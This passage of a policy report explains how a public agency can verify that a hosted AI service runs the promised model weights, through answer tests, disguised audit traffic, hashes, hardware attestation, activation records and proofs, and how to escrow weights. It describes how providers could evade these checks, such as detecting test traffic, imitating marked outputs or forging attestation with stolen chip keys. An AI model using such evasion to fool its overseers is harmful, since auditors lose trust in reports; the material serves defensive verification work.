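The tests covered four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and half of the summaries came from the wrong model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematical tasks, 97.5% on general tasks and all of them on programming tasks. For the pair of models hardest to tell apart, the detection rate was 87.4%. The marks barely affected the quality of answers on mathematics and programming. Lower precision was easy to detect in three of the models, but in the smallest the method caught only 4% to 45% of 8-bit copies, depending on the task.

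Rewriting a summary through another language removed many of the marked words and cut average detection on mathematics to 79%. Imitation was a bigger weakness, since a substitute trained on marked summaries passed as the promised model in up to 63% of cases. The test also covers only the summary, so it cannot show which model sorted the file if separate systems write the summary and the answer. A vendor willing to install the add-on could instead give an auditor stronger evidence from its own machines, though the auditor would need more access to them.

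### What to compare the service with

Every test needs reference answers from the promised model. For an open-weight model, the agency can download the weights and run a trusted copy. For a closed model bought through a reseller, it can use the developer's own service as the reference. If it buys a closed model directly from the developer, it can normally use only its own earlier recordings of the same service.

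| Method | Reference it needs | Use on a closed model bought from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of files | Known correct queues or earlier answers | Yes |
| Kernel test, Gao and colleagues | Trusted copy or earlier answers | Yes, against earlier answers |
| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | Trusted copy that the auditor runs | Only if the developer gives an auditor the weights |
| Token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier readings | Yes, if the service returns probabilities |
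| Identifying questions, Fang and colleagues | Official service | Yes, but only against earlier answers |
| List of permitted configurations, Lu and colleagues | Genuine model in each configuration | Only if the agency recorded each one earlier |
| Marked summaries, Zhang and colleagues | Auditor's secret word lists | Only if the developer takes part |

Earlier recordings can show that a service has changed since launch, but not that it was the promised model at launch. If the vendor was already serving a compressed copy on the first day, that copy becomes the agency's reference, and the test would flag a later switch to the promised model as a change.

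The agency can reduce this risk by making its recordings while an independent team is auditing the model. The auditors could run the same files on the weights they are inspecting, using the settings in the contract, and compare the answers with those from the live service. A match would be evidence that the live service uses the audited weights, though the test could miss some differences. Stronger proof would need evidence from the hardware.

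The agency could also send the same files to Claude through two sellers, Amazon's Bedrock and Anthropic's own service. If only one set of answers shifted, the agency would know which seller to question first. Matching answers would be weaker evidence about the weights, because both copies come from Anthropic, and differing answers might only reflect different filters or chips.

The agency also has to record the model's answers before anything goes wrong, because it cannot return to last month's model for a larger sample. Recording answers to 30,000 old files at launch would cost $1,500. With a reference set that large, each later sample needs only about 420 requests, instead of 585, to detect the rise in refusals from 2% to 5%. The agency should keep comparing new answers with this original set as well as with last week's, because a model that drifts slightly every week might never differ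 enough from the week before to trigger an alarm.

### Making tests look like ordinary work

A provider that recognises test traffic can treat it differently, for example by sending it to the promised model and other requests to a cheaper one. The agency would then accurately measure a service that its claimants do not receive. Even with an honest provider, test traffic can be unrepresentative if it all arrives at night, when the servers are less busy.

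Lu and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks affects whether an audit can be detected. They gave a simple text classifier ten examples of earlier audits and used it to pick out new ones, allowing it to mislabel 1% of ordinary requests. It detected at least 99.6% of audits that used invented programming tasks. When the audits used real problems from the same software projects as the ordinary traffic, it detected at most 1.1%, about the same as guessing.

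The agency's old case files are therefore better test material than general-knowledge questions or a single letter, even though those cost less. The agency should mix the files into the daily stream of claims and vary them, because sending the same few hundred every Monday would make the test easy to spot. With 30,000 recorded files, it could send 500 a week for more than a year without repeating any.

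## Linking the inspected copy to the running copy

An auditor examines the copy of a model that the vendor provides, but the agency's claims go to a different copy on other machines. Comparing the two copies' answers can suggest that the copies match, but it misses small or rare differences. Britain spent a decade on a similar problem with telephone equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer.

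### Britain's Huawei inspectors

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved the list of products to inspect, and Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. In 2018, about 38 staff evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*.

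The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but network equipment runs a binary, a file that a program called a compiler produces from the source code. Huawei compiled its code in China, so the inspectors tried to show "binary equivalence" by compiling the code they had read and checking that the result was equivalent to the file Huawei had released.

The inspectors' first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's delivery team had been sending them only part of the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that Huawei had promised the full code in December 2016 and appeared to have supplied it since 2017. Huawei's build process was still a problem. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and components with the same version number differed significantly. By early 2019 the inspectors had a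 repeatable build of one product, but no operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident the reviewed code was the code running in British networks. Careless engineering was enough to create this uncertainty. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

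The inspectors had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, but Huawei still treated binary equivalence as a special project for Britain. The inspectors also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, because the four operators were not running the same software. Huawei then promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. Binary equivalence identifies the software in use but does not show that it is good, and the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

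American sanctions then disrupted the inspections. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist that also covered the centre, which was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. After Washington tightened the rules in May 2020, the NCSC concluded that Huawei could no longer send the centre affected equipment, designs or binaries, and that Britain's strategy for managing the risk was "not viable" while that lasted. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list, but the NCSC also doubted that inspectors could gain confidence in products that Huawei redesigned to avoid American technology. In July 2020 the British government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

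The inspection depended on a government other than the buyer's or the vendor's. A state planning to inspect a model should therefore find out which countries' export rules cover the auditor's tools and the chips. Outsiders can no longer follow the Huawei inspections because the UK government has not published the oversight report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

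### Windows and TikTok

Microsoft has let selected governments read Windows source code since 2003. NATO and a Russian security agency signed up early, but governments under US trade embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran, could not join, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. They can read selected code online or visit centres in the United States, Ireland, Singapore and Brazil for up to two weeks.

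Visitors can also compare individual binaries with the ones Microsoft ships, as Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* explains. This is useful to a government that runs Windows because it has the shipped files on its own computers, whereas a customer of a hosted model has no file to compare.

TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, proposed letting an inspector control what its servers could run. Perault and Sacks (2023) described the plan in *Project Texas* after a company briefing. Perault's research centre had received TikTok funding. The American company Oracle would host the US service and review all its code alongside a second inspector approved by the US government. Oracle would then digitally sign the code that passed, and unsigned code could not run. Of the three precedents, this is the closest to what a state would need for a model, because it ties the inspection to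 the running copy.

The amount of code made the review slow. In a letter to TikTok's American operator, US senator Edward Markey cites a Justice Department declaration that there were two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated it would take three years to review them (Markey, 2026). He also notes the department's view that a review could not prove the features would serve only benign purposes. Markey adds that if ByteDance hid a harmful change in an urgent security patch, the operator would have to either release the patch without a full review or leave users exposed while it checked.

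In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American service. Oracle helps it review the code and hosts the recommendation algorithm, but also owns 15% of the venture, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Oracle therefore has a financial interest in the product it reviews. In May Markey (2026) asked Oracle for the contract terms of its review.

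### Recording what the auditor inspected

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The agency cannot reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the vendor can share it without giving away the model.

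Hashing even a very large model is quick. A model with 500 billion weights of one byte each takes up 500 gigabytes. A machine that reads two gigabytes a second would hash it in about four minutes.

The auditor should also hash the rest of the configuration the contract fixes, including the hidden instructions, filters, sampling settings and the software that runs the model. The auditor lists all these hashes in a document called a manifest and signs it. The agency can later use the manifest to check whether a server is using the configuration the auditor examined.

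Weights do not need compiling, which spares the auditor one of the Huawei inspectors' problems. The auditor can inspect and hash the same file that the servers load. But vendors often convert weights to lower precision or rearrange them for a particular chip, which changes the hash. The auditor then has to either repeat the conversion or hash and test the converted file separately. The serving software does need compiling, so the vendor needs the repeatable builds that Huawei struggled to produce.

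A hash also cannot show that the weights were trained only on the data the auditor searched. Repeating the training would be the most direct check, but it would be far too expensive for a model that took several months to train on thousands of chips.

### Checking the server before sending a file

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software loaded on it. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the basic software before running it. That software then sets up a protected area of memory that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

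Standard attestation may not cover the weights. The report from an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, covers the chip's own firmware and settings. The software in the protected area has to hash the weights as it loads them, add the hash to its report, and prevent anyone from changing the weights afterwards. The auditor has to review this software, since a faulty version could report the hash of one file and run another.

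When the agency has a claim to send, the check works as follows:

1. The agency's software sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The server returns a signed report containing that number, the hashes and a public key for encrypting the connection.
3. The agency's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the maker has not withdrawn the key.
4. It compares the hashes with the auditor's manifest.
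5. If everything matches, it encrypts the claim so that only the software in the protected area can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The encryption key stops the provider from showing the agency a report from an approved server and then reading the claim on a different server.

| Step | What it establishes | Who the agency has to trust |
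|---|---|---|
| Auditor records the hashes | Which files the auditor examined | The auditor, and whoever controls the machine that calculated the hashes |
| Chip signs its report | Which software and weights the server loaded | The chip maker, the reviewers of the loading software, and everyone with physical access to the chip |
| Agency checks the report | That it is recent and matches the manifest | The agency's own software, and the chip maker's list of withdrawn keys |
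| Agency sends the claim | That only the approved software can read it | The chip maker and the host, as before |

Attestation slows the service only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests to language models, and almost none for the largest model it tested, which had 70 billion weights. Those tests used a single AI chip. Leading models run across many chips, and encrypting the traffic between chips can slow the service further.

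A matching hash does not show that the model is good, because the weights may contain a hidden trigger that the auditor missed. The manifest also covers only what the parties put in it. For example, if the model looks up benefit rules stored elsewhere, someone could change its answers by editing those rules. Filters outside the protected area are less of a problem, because they cannot read the encrypted claim. If the vendor wants to screen claims for misuse, it has to move the filter inside, where the manifest can cover it.

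### Many servers and frequent updates

Suppose 400 servers can handle the agency's files. Each has its own signing key, but servers with the same setup should report the same hashes. If the vendor uses three kinds of chip, the manifest might need three sets of hashes. The agency's software checks each server when connecting to it. If a model is spread over several machines, the first machine has to check the others before passing on any part of the claim.

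This would have helped with Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025. If the manifest had not included the wrong servers' configuration, the agency's software would have rejected those servers. That would have delayed some claims, but the agency would have known why.

Every software update changes at least one hash, even if it only fixes a security flaw. The auditor could review the changes and sign a new manifest before the vendor starts the update. The agency would accept both the old and new hashes for a few days while the vendor updated its servers, then stop accepting the old ones. If the weights are pinned, their hash should stay the same throughout.

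A full review may take too long for an urgent repair. The agency could accept an emergency manifest signed only by the vendor, if the manifest expires after perhaps seven days unless the auditor approves it. This does not fully solve the problem Markey describes, because a harmful update could still run for a week.

A public log makes secret updates harder. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service that processes some requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in a log that it can add to but not quietly edit, and the devices will not send data to a server running unlisted software. An AI vendor could publish its manifests in a similar log. If it prepared a special version for one government, other people could see that an extra version existed, though they might not know what it did.

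### Recomputing some of the answers

An auditor can also check the vendor's work by running some of the same files again on a trusted machine. The vendor would store each request, its answer and the random seed, which is the number that determines the model's random choices. At the end of each day, it would send the agency a hash of these records. The agency would then choose files at random for the auditor to recompute. Because the vendor has already sent the hash, it cannot alter the records undetected after learning which files the agency chose.

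The vendor can keep the weights on its own site if the auditor controls the checking machine there. That one machine is much easier to protect than the whole fleet.

Linking the two copies is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. The number of other requests a server is handling can change the order of its calculations, which slightly changes the rounding. The researchers rewrote the calculations to avoid this and got 1,000 identical answers. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

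*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far an answer departs from what the trusted copy would produce with the same seed. Using 300 tokens of output, the method scored above 0.999, where 1 is perfect, at recognising a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers. The agency's model returns only a queue name for each file, so the auditor would have to combine the answers to a hundred or more files to get that much output.

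### Keeping records of the calculation

The auditor needs much less output if the vendor also saves some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. A second version of Karvonen and colleagues' method compresses these numbers and achieves the same score with two tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records only the largest activations. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output, while storing the full set for a small Llama model would take 262 kilobytes. One record for each of the agency's 250,000 files a year would take up about 65 megabytes. The auditor recalculates the activations and accepts small differences caused by rounding. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, instructions or numerical precision. Checking was up to 100 times faster than producing the original answer, because the auditor can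 process the whole text at once instead of generating it token by token.

These records let the auditor judge individual files. If a tenth of the traffic goes to another model and the test detects every substituted answer, a random sample of 30 files has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% of the traffic is substituted, the auditor would need about 300 files for a similar chance. Tests that use only the answers can require tens of thousands of files to detect a change affecting a tenth of the traffic.

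A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run that answer through the promised model to create a valid record. To catch this, the auditor also has to check that the promised model would have produced the same words with the recorded seed.

### Proving the whole calculation

With a cryptographic proof, the agency does not have to trust the chip or its host. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the vendor from changing them later. For each request, the vendor then produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave that answer. The agency can check the proof without seeing the weights.

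Producing the proof takes far longer than producing the answer. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang report proving a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took a few seconds. At 15 minutes each, the agency's thousand daily claims would take 250 machine-hours to prove, even if each answer took only one pass through the model. Leading models are many times larger and often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

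These proofs also don't allow rounding differences, so the vendor has to convert the model's arithmetic into an exact form. The converted model may answer slightly differently from the usual one. The agency could ask for proofs of only a few randomly chosen files, but even that would be impractical for a leading model at the speeds reported in 2024.

| Method | Published cost | Numerical noise | Main weakness |
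|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Overhead below 7% for most requests, on one chip | Not affected | Physical access to the chips |
| Recomputing answers | A second run of each sampled file | Exact match with special software, or a statistical margin | Needs a trusted machine with the weights |
| Records of activations | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus recomputation | Accepts small differences | A cheaper model can write the answer unless the auditor checks the wording too |
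| Cryptographic proof | Up to 15 minutes for 13 billion weights | Requires exact arithmetic | Too slow for leading models |

### The provider holds the chips

Attestation mainly protects cloud customers from hackers and dishonest administrators who attack through software, but the agency wants to use it to check the company that runs the servers. That company can open the machines, hire specialists and work in private for as long as it likes.

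In *TEE.fail*, published in 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain secret signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. With such keys, they could also make unprotected AI work appear to be running under Nvidia's protection. In *Battering RAM*, also published in 2025, a separate team defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device costing about $50. Intel and AMD responded that these products were not designed to prevent physical attacks.

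A provider with a stolen key could run a cheaper model and sign a report containing the approved hashes, and the report would pass every check by the agency's software. The chip maker can revoke a key it knows is stolen, but a provider that stole one from its own server would have no reason to report it.

Attestation would still catch accidental changes, which are probably more common than fraud of this kind. It would also stop a provider from cheating just by changing a setting. Staff would have to tamper with hardware and forge reports, and any of them might later tell an auditor.

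The agency can reduce the risk by having the model run on machines the vendor cannot access. On Bedrock, for example, Anthropic has no access to the accounts where Claude runs, so it could not easily forge a report. This arrangement does not help if the agency suspects Amazon or fears an order from the US government. The contract could also require a register of approved chips, cameras, tamper-evident seals and unannounced inspections. Recomputing a sample on the auditor's own machine adds a check that a stolen key alone would not defeat.

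### What vendors offer

No leading developer appears to offer ordinary customers of a hosted frontier model an attested hash of its weights, routine recomputation by an outside auditor or a cryptographic proof of its answers. The standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic provide for none of these. Brundage and colleagues include hardware checks only in AAL-4, their highest level of audit.

Some narrower services already use attestation. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses it when phones send requests to Gemini models in the cloud. Like Apple's service, it aims to protect users' data, and does not let a government choose a set of weights and check that they are in use. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil sell attested access to open-weight models, whose weights the agency can download and hash itself.

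An agency negotiating for a closed model today could start by having its auditor hash the weights and configuration, and requiring the vendor to keep the seeds and activation records for a random sample of requests. The hashes and records would give a later auditor something to check, though they would not prove which model was running.

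## Escrow: what is deposited, when it is released and whether it can be run

Audit rights and pinned versions help the agency only while the vendor keeps serving the model, so the agency needs escrow in case the service ends. The legal arrangements are well established for ordinary software, but a large model also needs expensive machines to run, and a foreign vendor may stop serving it for reasons that standard escrow agreements don't cover.

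### The three-party agreement

In an escrow agreement, the vendor is the depositor, the customer is the beneficiary, and an independent company, the agent, stores the material. The agreement lists what the vendor must deposit, how often it must update the deposit, and the conditions that entitle the customer to its release. It also limits what the customer may do with the material after release, typically to keeping its own system running.

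O’Connell, in *Software escrow*, interviewed Alex McCulloch of Escode, a British escrow agent, who explained how a release works under the company's standard terms:

1. The customer notifies Escode that a release condition has occurred, and Escode forwards the notice to the vendor.
2. The vendor has 14 days to send a counter-notice, arguing that the event did not happen or that it has fixed the problem.
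3. If the vendor sends no counter-notice, Escode releases the deposit.
4. If the vendor does object, the customer can start a dispute, and Escode appoints an independent expert to decide it.
5. If either side rejects the expert, they have seven days to agree on another. If they cannot, Escode asks an arbitration institution to choose.

The parties can agree on shorter periods. The benefits agency should do so because, even if the vendor raised no objection, the agency would receive about 10,000 new claims during those 14 days.

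Storing a deposit is cheap. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) quotes £750 to £1,250 for setup and £1,400 to £1,850 a year after that. Testing costs from £1,500 to more than £15,000. NCC Group, Escode's parent company, offers British public bodies escrow for cloud software for £1,805 per licence per year.

McCulloch warns that customers who let the vendor pay for escrow often stop checking the deposit. He recommends checking it every quarter, because a vendor in financial trouble becomes less willing to help. The agency needs to discover any missing files while the vendor still wants its business.

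### What agents offer for AI

Several agents now advertise escrow for AI, but their sales pages are evidence only of what they offer. Escode's version covers the weights, the training settings, descriptions of the training data and the hardware requirements. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* adds the customer's instructions and the connections to its other systems, with automatic daily updates. Cloud Industry Forum's *Protecting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a text from the agent Escrow London, proposes depositing source code and documentation but does not mention weights, so a vendor could meet those terms without handing over the model.

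Many AI products are one company's software built around another company's hosted model. For these products, Escode's list includes the access keys for the underlying model. The keys may help if the product's maker goes bankrupt, but they are useless if the model's developer withdraws it.

None of these pages names a leading developer as a depositor. There is also no public record of one depositing weights for a foreign state, although the parties might keep such an agreement secret.

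*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a proposal for allied states that goes further than escrow. A US-led partnership would train a frontier model and could then transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Those bodies would run the model from the start, so nobody would have to prove that a release condition had been met. It is unclear whether the US government would let a private developer transfer weights in the same way. The Trump administration has not published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing models with foreign governments among the unsettled points.

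### What a working deposit contains

Weights are only numbers, so the agency also needs the rest of the configuration it tested. The annex to its pinned-version clause already lists most of it, and the vendor can use that list for the deposit.

| Item | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights at the precision used in service | A copy converted to another precision may sort some files differently |
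| Serving software, with its source code and build instructions | It turns a file into numbers, runs the model and turns the result back into text |
| Hidden instructions and sampling settings | They affect which queue the model chooses |
| Filters | The agency may need them for safety, and their absence would change which files the model refuses |
| Document reader and other tools | Without them the model may receive only part of a claim |
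| Documentation and a hardware list | The agency's engineers have to install and repair the system without the vendor |
| Licence | The agency needs permission to run the model, repair it and hire contractors |
| Keys and passwords | The deposit may be encrypted |
| Reference files with recorded answers | They show whether the copy behaves like the hosted service |

The licence needs particular care. A right to "use" the weights might not cover further training, which the agency may need in order to correct a flaw after the deposit is released. The serving software may also contain other companies' components, which the vendor cannot license on its own.

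The software must be able to start without contacting the vendor. If it checks a licence on the vendor's servers each morning, it will fail during the kind of cutoff it was deposited for. It must also run on chips the agency can obtain. Software written for Google's chips, for example, will not run on Nvidia's without changes.

### Testing the deposit

Escrow agents sell tests at several levels, and a deposit can pass a cheap test even if nobody could run it. Codekeeper, one of these agents, warns that an AI deposit may pass a check of its files and still fail because some weights are missing or the system depends on something outside the deposit.

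| Test | What the agent or agency does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Checks that every listed file is present, readable and free of viruses | Files that do not work together |
| Build | Compiles the serving software and loads the weights | Wrong answers from a model that loads correctly |
| Full rebuild | Installs everything on clean machines without the vendor's help and runs the reference files | Whether the agency's own staff and machines could do it |
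| Live drill | The agency processes a day's real claims on the copy | Problems that appear only after weeks of use |

If an auditor has already inspected the model, the agent can compare the hashes of the deposited files with the auditor's signed manifest. This takes minutes and shows that the vendor deposited the files the auditor examined, but not that they run.

A full rebuild gives the agency much better evidence, because its engineers could run the 2,000 reference files and count how many end up in a different queue. If the contract treats a shift of more than 1.5% as a reason to investigate the hosted service, the same margin can apply to the copy. The agency should repeat the rebuild whenever it moves to a new model version. The British inspectors responsible for checking Huawei's source code went for years without the complete code.

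### Machines to run it

Closed developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, gives an idea of the hardware a very large one needs. At four bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Eighteen Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold them, but would have almost no memory left for the claims themselves and might be slow. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips designed for AI work), linked as a single large machine.

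Woodward and Rogoyski also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. That is $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 64 chips would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. The yearly cost below assumes that the equipment lasts four years, electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, and four engineers cost $150,000 each.

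| Yearly cost of 64 accelerators | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $480,000 | $800,000 |
| Electricity, running all year | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| Engineers | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $1.19 million | $1.55 million |

The agency spends $12,500 a year on the hosted model, and standby machines of its own would cost about a hundred times as much. If a hundred public bodies of the same size shared the machines, each would pay $12,000 to $15,500. Together they would send about one file a second around the clock, and a drill would show whether 64 chips could keep up. They would also need spare parts or a second set of machines, since one broken link could stop the whole system.

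A ministry could use the machines for research or a different model, and pause that work in an emergency. Renting looks cheaper. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost about $4,600 a day, and the agency would pay only during a drill or a cutoff. But if a vendor cut off a whole country, its other customers there would be looking for machines on the same day, so the agency would need a reservation, preferably with a company outside the home government's reach.

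Woodward and Rogoyski suggest tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a state that wants to run models for its government and critical services more generally. An escrow agreement adds little to the cost of such a programme, but it is of very little use to a state that has no machines to run the model on.

### When the vendor goes bankrupt

A bankrupt American company can often cancel contracts that both sides still have to perform. In 1985 a US appeals court let one such company cancel Lubrizol's licence to a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which protects customers who hold a licence to intellectual property. If the bankrupt company rejects the licence, the customer can keep its rights to the material as it stood when the bankruptcy case began, as long as it keeps paying. The protection also covers agreements that supplement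 the licence, so lawyers usually state in an escrow agreement that it supplements the licence.

A customer of a hosted model may have no licence for section 365(n) to protect, because it has bought the model's answers without any right to the weights. The agency should therefore obtain a licence to the weights when it signs the contract, and promise not to use it until the weights are released. A licence that begins only when the vendor becomes insolvent is riskier, because American bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce terms that change a contract just because one side is insolvent. For the same reason, "the service has stopped for ten days" is a safer release condition than "the vendor has filed for bankruptcy".

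The company that owns the weights also has to sign. A European agency's contract may be with the vendor's Irish subsidiary while the American parent owns the weights. In that case the parent should grant the licence and join the escrow agreement.

Other countries can offer customers less protection. English law has no equivalent of section 365(n), and in Germany an insolvency administrator can generally choose whether to perform a contract that neither side has completed. The agency also has to consider what would happen to the deposit if the escrow agent went bankrupt.

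A large developer's bankruptcy might not end its service. Woodward and Rogoyski think another company would probably acquire a failing developer, though prices and the pace of new models could change. The agency's contract should bind any new owner to keep the deposit up to date.

### When a solvent vendor stops

A vendor that withdraws its service under a government order may be financially healthy and not in breach of contract, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms allow them to suspend service when the law requires it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that continuity planning had overlooked this case because the provider has not failed and cannot fix the problem. Neither Escode nor Codekeeper lists a government order among its usual release conditions. Escode's *Negotiating a Software Escrow Agreement* (2023) says that the parties can add to the standard list, which covers bankruptcy,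 administration and failure to maintain the software.

Codekeeper suggests several extra release conditions for AI, including large price rises, the sudden replacement of a model and performance that stays below an agreed benchmark. These would lead to more disputes than bankruptcy does. The vendor could say the benchmark was unrepresentative or the agency's instructions had caused the decline. Few vendors would agree to release weights every time they retired a version, since they retire one every year or two.

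To cover a political cutoff, the agency could set a release condition that is met when the named snapshot has failed to answer test requests for ten days in a row, whatever the reason. The escrow agent could send the requests itself, which would leave little to dispute. The vendor would reasonably want an exception for a customer it had suspended for breaking the rules, and an expert could have 48 hours to decide whether the exception applied.

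Even then, escrow might come too late for a short interruption. The US government sent Anthropic its directive on 12 June 2026, and international access to the more widely used of the two models returned on 1 July, 19 days later. Under Escode's standard terms, a customer that asked for a release on the first day could have received the deposit on 26 June at the earliest, leaving five days to install and test the model before hosted access returned. For a cutoff of that length, caseworkers sorting by hand or a second supplier would be more useful. Escrow is better suited to a withdrawal lasting months, although the release may itself be an export that the home government controls.

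### Microsoft's code in Switzerland

The nearest large precedent is for cloud software and covers political withdrawal. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required the company to suspend its European services, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep those services running. Microsoft also promised to fight any government's order to stop its cloud operations in Europe.

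In November 2025 Microsoft reached an agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, which was building a cloud service for German public bodies. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) says the agreement is meant to ensure continuity if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* reports that Delos would take over the affected customers' work and have access to the source code. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, which parties often use before they settle binding details.

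Microsoft's promise to fight orders is now legally binding in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, according to the company's *One year on* (2026). The Swiss deposit may not yet have been in place in February 2026, when Microsoft still wrote that it "will store" the copies in Switzerland.

The plan has one large advantage over an ordinary deposit because Delos, which uses data centres in Germany with German staff, has machines and experience of running Microsoft's software. A state that wants model escrow could similarly choose a domestic operator before any cutoff and have it take part in the tests.

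The Swiss promise is incomplete as escrow, though. In its announcement, Microsoft mentions no independent agent, update schedule or test of the copies, and it refers only to code. If the benefits agency used an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, Delos might be able to restart the surrounding service but not have the model. Microsoft would probably need OpenAI's agreement to deposit the weights.

### The risk of theft

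Developers have a serious objection to depositing weights, which is that every escrow vault gives attackers another place to try to steal them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a frontier model's weights are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power, data and engineering. A thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would keep weights in a few data centres so that outsiders could monitor their use, and warns that protecting them against the most capable states could take many years. A vendor may well doubt that an escrow agent charging less than £2,000 a year can defend its vault.

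Encryption reduces this risk considerably. The vendor can encrypt the weights before depositing them and split the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. If the agent, the agency, the vendor, a court and a second escrow company each hold one share, the vendor cannot block a release alone, and someone who broke into the vault would get only 1.4 terabytes of unreadable data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter method called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and a third party must supply a key before anyone can deploy the model. Unlike encrypting a finished file, this would require chips designed for the purpose.

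The protection weakens as soon as someone decrypts the weights to run them, which happens during every full rebuild and continuously after a release. Rebuild tests could take place offline at a site the vendor approves, but after a release the agency would have to guard the model.

A vendor has good reason to refuse to deposit a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. An agency that sorts benefit claims does not need that ability, and could ask the vendor to deposit a smaller model that had passed the same sorting test as the larger one. The smaller model would do less harm if stolen and would need fewer machines to run.

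### Old copies and open-weight models

Weights do not deteriorate in storage, so if a snapshot sorts the agency's files well in January, the deposited copy should sort the same files equally well a year later. The surrounding software needs more attention, because people will discover security flaws in it and newer machines may not support it. Benefit rules will also change. After a release, the agency would have to handle all of this without the vendor.

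Each pinned version also needs its own deposit and rebuild. In the four-year contract discussed earlier, the first model has five months left when the service begins and each later one lasts 14 months, so the agency would use five versions and need five deposits.

An old model is a bigger handicap in work such as cyber defence, where attackers keep getting better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that many defensive tasks, such as reviewing logs and deciding which flaws to repair first, do not need the latest model. But they regard an older model as a minimum that will not let a country keep up with its attackers.

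The strongest argument against spending much effort on escrow is that open-weight models can quickly catch up with closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the release of Kimi K3 as evidence. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, a downloadable model would match a newly deposited closed model in about that time. For the other eleven months of a 14-month version, the agency would be paying to store a model that was weaker, on average, than one it could download.

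The gap may be wider than that. ORF Middle East reports that CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. Before relying on any open-weight model, the agency would have to test the model on agency files and probably rewrite the instructions it gives the model. An escrowed copy of the model it already uses would need much less adjustment. But the agency can prepare the open-weight model and practise with it as often as it likes, without the vendor's consent.

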